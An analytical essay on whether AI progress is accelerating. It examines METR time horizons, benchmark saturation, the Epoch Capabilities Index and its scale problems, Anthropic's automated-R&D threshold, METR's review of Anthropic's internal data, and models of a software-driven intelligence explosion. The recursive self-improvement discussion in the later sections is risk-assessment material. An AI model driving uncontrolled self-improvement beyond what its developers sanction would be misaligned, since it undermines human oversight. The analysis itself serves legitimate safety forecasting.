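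Uneven ability would have a similar effect. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). An agent that can't do certain kinds of work, however short the task, will struggle to reach 80% overall. This limitation matters to employers, but a 50% horizon hides it.

If the workplace horizon stayed 33 times shorter than the benchmark horizon, it would follow the same trend about five doublings later, or 18 months at METR's current rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Impossible tasks and familiarity with the code can't easily explain the slower growth, since both should lower the horizon by a similar factor in June and in October.

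But the claim rests on a few months at one company, and the work may have changed during that time. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks. If people give agents harder work as they improve, the success rate on tasks of a given length can stay flat even when the agents are much better.

To rule this out, a tester would have to give successive models the same workplace tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) provides a possible starting point. Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard it sets for employees. If Epoch repeats those tasks with later models, it can measure how fast the gap is closing.

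## Benchmarks and the Epoch index: can acceleration be measured?

METR's time horizon mostly covers software. A more popular argument for acceleration, which covers many subjects, is that AI systems now saturate benchmarks sooner than they used to. People often support it with a chart from *Dynabench* (Kiela et al., 2021), which sets the first score on each benchmark to −1 and human performance to 0, then plots the best score over time. Programs took well over a decade to match people on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, but only about a year on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018.

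Four later benchmarks bring the chart up to date. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. FrontierMath consists of unpublished mathematics problems, some at research level. Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions from experts in many fields.

| Benchmark | Released | Best score at release | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
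| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% | above 90% by early 2025 |
| GPQA | November 2023 | 39% | 88% in December 2024 |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | under 2% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | under 10% | 38% in November 2025 |

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with doctorates in the relevant subject scored 65% on GPQA. Models therefore went from far below experts to well above them in about a year. Models have little left to gain on MMLU because 6.5% of its questions contain errors. The latest FrontierMath score comes from Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The last figure in the table, which Google reported for Gemini 3 Pro, is a year old.

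### Why saturation times mislead

These benchmarks don't continue the trend in the chart. Models took more than three years to reach 90% on MMLU, much longer than they took to match people on GLUE, and FrontierMath lasted longer than GPQA. MMLU lasted longer because its questions were much harder for the models of its day, not because AI slowed down after 2019.

The authors of a benchmark choose that starting difficulty with current models in view. A test that every model passes can't rank them, and neither can one that every model fails completely, so authors look for questions that are just out of reach. How far out of reach is up to them. The time to saturation is roughly the distance from the starting score to the top, divided by the speed of progress, and the chart shows only the result of that division. (The three versions of ARC-AGI also lasted for shorter and shorter periods, with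 the same ambiguity.)

The range of difficulty within a benchmark also affects how fast scores rise. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares benchmarks to instruments with a limited range, because they register improvement only in models whose ability is close to the difficulty of the questions. If all the questions are about equally hard, a small improvement in the models can raise the score from near zero to near 100%. Scores rise more slowly on a benchmark with a wide range of difficulty, but they are noisier because there are few questions at any one level.

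A sudden jump on a single benchmark is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of a model that gains 20 points on a set of 300 FrontierMath problems by solving 60 more of them. The model might have improved at mathematics in general, or it might have gained one skill that all 60 problems required, and its score would be the same either way.

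### How the Epoch index combines benchmarks

Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get around the short life of individual benchmarks. It combines 41 of them into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The formula that connects them is

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the same logistic function as in METR's formula, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A high α means the score rises steeply as C passes D.

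A computer estimates C, D and α by searching for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. This works even though most models have been tested on only a few of the benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

Models that have taken more than one test make the comparison possible. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.1. Model A has taken only the easy test and scored 73%, which puts its capability 10 points above that test's difficulty. Model B has taken only the hard test and also scored 73%, so it is 10 points above that test's difficulty. Model C has taken both, scoring 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one, which puts it 20 points above the easy test and level with the hard one. The hard test must then be 20 points harder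 than the easy one, so B must be 20 points more capable than A, even though they have never taken the same test.

The index's zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit uses no information about release dates or computation, so any trend over time has to come from the scores.

The slopes explain much of the variation in saturation times. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty: ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with a slope of 0.08. Models need to gain about 13 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 points to do the same on WeirdML. If the best models gain 14 points a year, that takes 11 months for ARC-AGI and 30 months for WeirdML. At only 6 points a year, ARC-AGI would still take 26 months. If a field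 switched from broad benchmarks to narrow ones, its benchmarks could saturate sooner even while its progress slowed by more than half.

A single number can't capture everything about a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images. The problem is worse when people are on the same scale, because some tasks that are trivial for people are hard for AI models. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore estimates four abilities for each test-taker instead of one. When only AI models are compared, though, one number predicts most scores fairly well.

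### A change of pace in 2024

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tried to detect acceleration. Its method fits two straight lines that meet at whichever date fits the data best, and raises an alarm if the second line is at least twice as steep as the first. In simulated data where the pace of progress doubled, the alarm usually came within two or three months. But in simulations without acceleration, it went off 38% of the time on average. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 ÷ 0.38, or about 2.6. If someone thought there was a 20% chance that progress had sped up, an alarm would raise that chance to about 40%.

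On real data, the method found a bend in April 2024, after which the slope was 1.95 times as steep, just short of the threshold. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, which extended the data back to 2021, estimated that scores rose by about 8 points a year before that month and 15 after. It cautioned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a more careful study, which fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the second version of WeirdML. The simplest curve was a single straight line, meaning a constant pace. Another had separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and a third was a line that could bend once, at any date. Four more curved upwards smoothly (a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic,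 a power law and an exponential). The last was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

A more flexible curve can usually fit past data more closely even when it is wrong, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to early data only, such as ECI scores up to June 2024, and measured how far off the curve was over the next six months. Then it added the next result and repeated the test. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly so that a company that released its improvements in many small steps wouldn't appear to be progressing faster.

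On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up. The pair of lines described the data best overall, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures. The study is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence about whether it sped up once or has kept accelerating.

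Later scores look more like a one-time increase in pace than continuing acceleration. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best ECI score had risen along a straight line since the first reasoning models in September 2024, by 14 points a year compared with 6 for other models. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5, within a point of that line. By mid-August no model had beaten it, which left the best score two points below the line. If the pace had still been increasing, the scores would have been above the line by then, unless something else was slowing them down.

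The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions unlike those in which companies have recently trained them. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest change of pace.

The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best. Because a computer can check the answers, these subjects are also convenient to test, so they are where researchers have benchmarks that span several generations of models. Researchers may not be able to tell whether progress also accelerated in other fields, such as legal advice or management.

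### Did reasoning models cause it?

The timing suggests that reasoning models caused at least part of the acceleration. On Epoch AI's two trend lines, the first reasoning models were almost 5 points ahead of other models in September 2024, or about nine months of progress at the older pace. The steeper slope then continued for almost two years.

The scores of models without reasoning training complicate this explanation. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, the best model almost a year later, scored 126.5. Over the following year, the best score among these models rose to 137.6, with GPT-4.5. The line of 6 points a year therefore averages a flat year and a year in which they gained 11 points, not far below the reasoning models' pace. The bend that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found in April 2024 also came five months before the first reasoning model.

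GPT-4 may have been unusually capable for its release date, which would make the year after it look unusually slow. Its score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from about 121 to 130. Epoch AI adds that its division between reasoning models and others is a proxy for several changes that came within a few months of one another, including more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. Some of those changes could have helped models that don't write out their reasoning.

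AI systems speeding up AI research are unlikely to have caused the acceleration. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, points out that the bend came at least 18 months before AI coding tools were of much help to researchers. This dating rests on anecdotes, but it would have to be wrong by more than a year to change the conclusion. If AI systems had been the cause, the acceleration would be a much stronger sign that AGI was near, because faster research could lead to still better systems.

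### No fixed unit of capability

All of this assumes that a point on the index means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI claims this in its FAQ, saying that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and that changes in the slope show faster or slower progress. Gregory Lewis disputes this in his August 2026 essay *General capability*, arguing that AI has no good y-axis.

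A scale whose units are equal in this way is called an interval scale. Temperature in degrees Celsius is one, since each extra degree is the same amount hotter, but exam marks usually aren't. If Alice gets 3 out of 10, Ben 4 and Carol 6, Carol probably knows the most, but we can't conclude that the gap in knowledge between Carol and Ben is exactly twice the gap between Ben and Alice. This matters for measuring acceleration, which requires comparing gaps.

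Suppose four models appear six months apart, with time horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. The third column below counts doublings, which is the same as taking the logarithm. The last column gives each model's success rate on tasks that take people one hour, calculated from the slope of METR's curve.

| Model | Horizon in hours | Doublings from one hour | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
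| First | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 64% |
| Third | 4 | 2 | 77% |
| Fourth | 8 | 3 | 86% |

Measured in hours, progress accelerates, with gains of 1, 2 and 4. Measured in doublings, it is steady, with a gain of 1 each time. On one-hour tasks it slows, with gains shrinking from 14 points to 9. The models are the same in every column, and the data don't show which column measures capability.

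Lewis argues that hours can't be the right unit for capability. METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than twice its estimate for Opus 4.5. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one upgrade would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The logarithm of the horizon gives more sensible results. Lewis suggests this is because the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty relative to that person's ability. He could recall an answer from the multiplication table in a moment, but would need weeks with textbooks to answer a question from a doctoral exam in mathematics. On this view, the exponential growth in METR's chart partly reflects how much longer people take on harder tasks.

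The ECI does not use hours, but it depends on the shape of σ. Under the logistic formula, a rise from 85% to 95% on a benchmark represents three times as much capability as a rise from 50% to 60%. Under a straight line, the two rises would be equal. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried both and found that they fitted the scores almost equally well. Lewis considers this a fairly small problem in itself, since both give much the same broad picture, but it means that the size of an ECI point is partly a convention.

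The index's results can also differ from people's impressions. On the index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may have been twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people were more impressed by the earlier step. This may be because there is little data on older models. Lewis responds that the index was never guaranteed to match people's impressions.

He thinks the ECI and METR's horizon show nearly the same thing in different units. When the index was launched, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, fairly close to the 3.6 months that METR reported in November. The ECI chart shows a gentle straight line and the horizon chart a steepening curve, and people have used both as evidence about where AI is heading.

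### One artefact in two measures

The agreement between the two measures is usually taken as evidence of the acceleration. Lewis suspects that both may have shown faster progress in 2024 because researchers changed the tests at about the time companies changed the models.

For the ECI, he points to a burst of new benchmarks from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models are best at these skills, so the index may have shifted towards measuring what the new models do well. The newer benchmarks' slopes are also about 1.5 times as steep on average. The fitting procedure is supposed to correct for slopes, but it assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, only shifted or stretched. If that assumption is wrong, some of the change in the tests can look like a change in the models.

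METR's original set of tasks divides more clearly into two kinds. Roughly the shortest quarter are single steps, such as choosing the right file, and most of the rest are complete pieces of work. Lewis finds that the best models' progress sped up as they moved from the first group to the second. This could happen even if the models kept improving at the same rate, for the same reason that all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates gains on *CL-bench*. If a model's success rate on single steps rises from 95% to 98%, its chance of completing a 20-step task rises from 36% to 67%.

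Fithian's reanalysis found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, which also suggests that METR's scale is uneven in the range that models were crossing in 2024. The two accounts differ on why it is uneven, but together they make it risky to treat METR's bend as independent confirmation of Epoch AI's.

Lewis's explanation also accounts for WeirdML, the exception. WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, so it involves no switch from old tests to new ones, and it shows no bend. But Epoch AI's explanation predicts the same result, since companies had not trained their models for that kind of task. The WeirdML result therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations.

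He acknowledges that this falls short of proof. The newer benchmarks might be more sensitive, and the index might have corrected for that properly. He didn't recalculate the ECI with only older or only newer benchmarks, partly because so little data would be left that noise could hide a real bend. The explanation also has to account for what models can visibly do. In early 2024 they solved almost none of the problems that later went into FrontierMath, and by September 2026 they solved nearly all of them. That is a large improvement by any measure, but it doesn't show that models improved faster than they had before.

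### What survives a change of scale

A natural reply to Lewis is that a scale can be informative without equal units. If scores on a fixed scale follow a straight line for years and then suddenly depart from it, something must have happened, even if nobody knows what a point represents.

For a sharp bend, this reply is mathematically sound. Suppose that the index is some smooth, steadily rising function f of true capability. Then

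slope of index = f′(capability) × slope of capability

f′ is how fast the index rises per unit of capability. It has the same value just before and just after the bend, so it cancels when one slope is divided by the other. If the index suddenly rises twice as fast, capability does too, whatever f is. For example, if a model series reaches a one-hour horizon just as its doubling time drops from eight months to four, the slope doubles on the logarithmic scale. It also doubles when the horizon is measured in minutes, from about 5 minutes a month to about 10.

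Unlike a sudden break, a gradual acceleration can disappear when the scale changes, because a suitable change of scale can turn any smooth upward curve into a straight line. This limits what the 2024 data can show. The September analysis rests on 23 record-setting models, and Epoch AI's own tests couldn't clearly distinguish a sudden break from several smoothly rising curves. Lewis's objection also challenges the word "fixed". If the tests changed at the same time as the models, f has its own corner and no longer cancels out.

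So the reply gives good reason to investigate an unexpected bend, but not to believe its estimated size. The best models have probably improved faster in mathematics and programming since 2024, but the measures are not enough to show that AI progress has doubled in speed.

Many useful claims don't depend on the size of a unit. Any sensible scale gives the same rankings, the same dates for milestones, such as when a model first passed the experts on GPQA, and the same delays between models. For example, Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, scored above OpenAI's best model of February and below its best of March. It was therefore four to five months behind on any scale that keeps the three models in the same order, though the margins of error overlap.

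The resources needed to reach a fixed level also have real units, as in Dorner's frame counts on Atari. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold a year. This estimate is very uncertain, with factors ranging from 1 to 50, and the calculation still uses the index to compare models whose scores aren't exactly equal. But asking how quickly the required resources fall makes sense on any scale, and the answer is more informative about learning speed than the slope of the index.

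Lewis prefers economic measures such as revenue and employment, because people already know why they matter. But these measures lag, and a trend isn't safe to extrapolate just because its units are meaningful. One reader pointed out in a reply to Lewis's essay that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

To get an early warning, a tester could choose a set of tasks in advance, include many that no current model can do, and announce what change in slope would count as acceleration. This would remove the suspicion that the tasks were chosen to match the models' progress, at least until models could do all of them. Anthropic, which keeps its own version of the index, has set a threshold for acceleration.

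## Anthropic's acceleration threshold and METR's assessment of it

Anthropic specified in advance what kind of acceleration would worry it, whereas forecasters interpreted most of the earlier signs after the fact. METR then checked the company's internal data. The threshold is part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing the most severe risks from its models. The version that took effect in July lists abilities that call for stronger safeguards. One is automated research and development (R&D), meaning AI that can do the work of large, top-tier research teams or dramatically accelerate it. For now, Anthropic tests for this only in AI research, partly because faster AI progress could very quickly bring on the other dangers the policy covers.

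### What counts as dramatic acceleration

A model would meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. Anthropic will also consider the threshold met if automation dramatically accelerates AI progress, even if people still do some of the research.

In that case, AI capabilities overall must be improving at twice the baseline rate, or Anthropic must expect them to. The baseline is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher. Automated research or engineering must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

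Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, training computation triples in a baseline year and better algorithms triple what each unit of computation achieves, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, which a company would have to achieve in one year to double the rate.

Anthropic's threshold is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity. The February 2026 version of the policy described compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one, and some readers pointed out that this could refer to productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant overall capabilities.

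Crossing the threshold mainly prompts Anthropic to reassess the risks and doesn't oblige it to stop development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in a public roadmap. These include much stronger security and a complete record of critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for threats. The policy also requires an outside review if Anthropic publishes a heavily redacted risk report on a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, but it doesn't promise to follow its strictest recommendations if other developers don't.

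### Why the cause matters

In the policy's example, a company could reach 81-fold growth by increasing its training computation 27-fold while algorithms improve at their usual threefold rate. Keeping up that pace for a second year would require another 27-fold increase in computation, to 729 times the original amount. No company could buy computation at that rate for long.

The company could also get 81-fold growth from a 27-fold improvement in algorithms and the usual tripling of computation. If AI systems found the algorithmic improvements, the next models would be better researchers and might find further improvements faster. Because of this feedback, the acceleration could be a sign of much larger changes to come.

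The difference is not absolute, because computation can also help pay for more computation. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a cycle in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. But this cycle depends on customers continuing to spend more and on manufacturers building enough chips, whereas a company can use a better algorithm on chips it already has.

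Outsiders had trouble telling the two causes apart when Claude Mythos Preview scored far above Anthropic's earlier trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considered whether the jump came from an unusual amount of computation, since leaked information suggested that the model was larger than earlier ones. If so, later models might return to a slower pace. Checking this required access to Anthropic's records because the public had no reliable estimates of the computation used for recent models.

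### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not test Anthropic's unreleased models themselves, and Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they didn't ask to.

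METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on both indexes, says the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. METR compared how fast scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they had risen since.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
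|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. Changing those assumptions produced the range from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

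METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would make its later progress look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which could make the comparison with their models misleading. METR also warned that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 and that the benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

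Epoch AI found no such change in the best public scores, which rose along a nearly straight line from September 2024 to September 2026. The two results can both be right because Epoch AI's line follows the best model from any company, so a company that moves from behind the leaders to the front will improve faster than the line. METR also included models that Anthropic had not released, dating each from when most employees could use it.

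Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to about 1.9 once the analysis included those unreleased models. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Several later models above the old trend make a lasting change in pace more likely. With only public models, one could still argue that Mythos had caused a single jump and that the pace had not otherwise changed.

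AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's narrower conclusion concerns capabilities on well-specified tasks. A company's models could improve at those tasks twice as fast as before while their judgment about open-ended problems improved more slowly.

### How much of it AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. Brinsa reports that one researcher thought colleagues had sometimes left ideas untested when they needed a day or two of work, and that with AI's help they now tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

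Most of AI's contribution seems to come from helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported "signs of life".

Excluding training computation still leaves the computation used to run AI assistants and experiments. If Anthropic gave each researcher far more computation for AI assistance, the resulting speedup would count as acceleration from AI, even though some of it would come from buying more computation. It would also be hard to repeat unless the company could keep adding chips or make the assistants cheaper to run.

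Outsiders can't check METR's attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

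The 80% figure is therefore expert testimony, and its value depends on METR's independence. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, and kept control of its methods and conclusions. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between capabilities and safety. However, Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the finding probably does not just reflect the researchers' expectations.

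### Whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold

Anthropic had earlier argued that such risks were low, based partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted that the models of the time posed very little risk of this kind, but objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

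In August, Anthropic published a new risk report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) gives the company's position that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a figure above two "plausible". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

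METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In November, Anthropic moved closer to METR's position, saying in the document it filed before selling shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further, concluding that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted material.

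The measured acceleration depends partly on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with a period that may have been unusually slow, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate without significant AI help. If that rate were, hypothetically, 20% higher than the one METR used, a 1.9-fold acceleration would fall to about 1.6-fold.

The policy also requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI. Suppose that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and that AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. Other factors alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI would have multiplied that by only 1.6. For AI to double the pace under the same 80% assumption, total progress would have to be about 2.7 times the old rate, which is within METR's 95% interval but near the top.

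These calculations make it less certain that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, though they don't show that it hasn't. The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet observed, and it requires only that a substantial contribution from automation be plausible. An early warning should not depend on whether the true figure is 1.8 or 2.1, especially when reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

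### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. The argument has three steps, each with its own assumption.

The starting point is that capabilities depend on training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra assumes that computation keeps growing at its old rate, so algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. If they normally account for a share s of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, then making total progress a times as fast requires algorithmic progress to be

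1 + (a − 1) ÷ s

times as fast. With a = 2 and s = ½, algorithms must improve three times as fast. This matches the policy's example, where they have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold. With s = ⅔, the answer is 2.5. Cotra uses a wider range of two to three, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments are about equally important and combine according to a Cobb–Douglas formula, a common tool in economics:

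research speed = labour^½ × experiment computation^½

If computation for experiments stays on its old trend, labour has to increase by the square of the research speedup. A two- to threefold speedup therefore requires four to nine times as much labour.

Cotra's last assumption is that ideas get harder to find. Researchers make the easiest improvements first, so faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. Hiring continues at about the old rate, so AI has to provide a growing amount of labour to maintain the faster pace. Cotra estimates that the necessary increase in labour after several months of accelerated progress is perhaps tenfold, though it could be much more or less.

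METR's uncertainty grows quickly over these steps. The table uses s = ½ and omits the last adjustment for harder ideas.

| Total progress | Algorithmic progress required | Labour required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times as fast | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 3 times as fast | 5 times | 25 times |

The result also depends on the balance between labour and experiments. For the middle row, the labour required would be 4.7 times the old amount if the exponent on labour were ⅔, and 22 times if it were ⅓. The tenfold estimate is reasonable given Cotra's assumptions, but it isn't a measurement.

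Cotra compares a tenfold increase to everyone at Anthropic having ten days for each day that passes outside. This is more valuable than hiring ten times as many people, who would get in one another's way and duplicate work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the same idea to define a fourfold speedup. AI would have to be as useful as letting every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed, including time spent thinking and in meetings. According to the post, it was very unlikely that Anthropic's models had achieved even this fourfold speedup at the time.

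Anthropic's staff gave a figure close to Cotra's, reporting in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR considered this very loose evidence. In a broader survey on AI use in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew from past research that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

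Counting lines of code has similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) suggested in July that AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same job, and that people may be using it to write code that wasn't worth writing before. METR also guessed there that overall R&D would double in speed when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. That is close to the fourfold increase that Cotra's square rule gives for a doubling of research speed, so most of the difference between 3.5 and ten seems to come from Cotra's other two steps.

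### Whether the acceleration compounds

Progress can speed up once and then stay at the new pace. METR's analysis of AECI scores shows one period of progress followed by a faster one, which doesn't establish that the pace is still rising. Cotra's argument that ideas get harder to find provides some indirect evidence, though. If AI has to contribute more and more labour to keep progress at twice the old rate, then a steady doubled rate means AI's contribution is growing.

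Cotra expects better models to speed up researchers further, and those researchers to build still better models. A naive extrapolation of this cycle leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation holds only if each improvement in AI produces enough new research to offset the growing difficulty of the next one.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at GovAI, models when a software-driven intelligence explosion would happen. In such an explosion, AI progress keeps accelerating even if the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. Earlier models treated research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers could replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT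 models.

He therefore separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with each unit of computation on those tasks. For each, he calculates a return, which is the number of doublings that result from doubling all the research done so far:

efficiency return = λη ÷ β

capability return = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β)

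Here η is how fast efficiency rises as AI technology improves, and μ is how fast the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. σ measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. An explosion occurs only if both returns are above 1.

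A high return on one side can't make up for a low return on the other. If AI becomes extremely efficient but can do only half of the tasks, people doing the other half will hold up the work. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, total research output could then be at most about six times what people would produce alone, however much computation the AI had. A tenfold increase like Cotra's would require AI to be able to do at least 59% of the tasks. Conversely, if AI can do every task but has just enough computation to match the human workforce, it can only double total output.

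Tadepalli estimated capability growth from METR's time horizons and efficiency growth from published studies of algorithms. The capability return was 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), and the efficiency return was 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). He then ran a simulation many times, drawing each input at random from its range of uncertainty, and an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs.

The model behind the 49% leaves out the computation needed for training and experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of computation for either would stop the process. Some of its inputs could also change as AI improves. The 49% is therefore not a forecast of the chance of runaway AI progress. An explosion in this sense could also be gradual. With a return of 1.07, doubling all the research done so far would eventually raise the growth rate by only about 5%.

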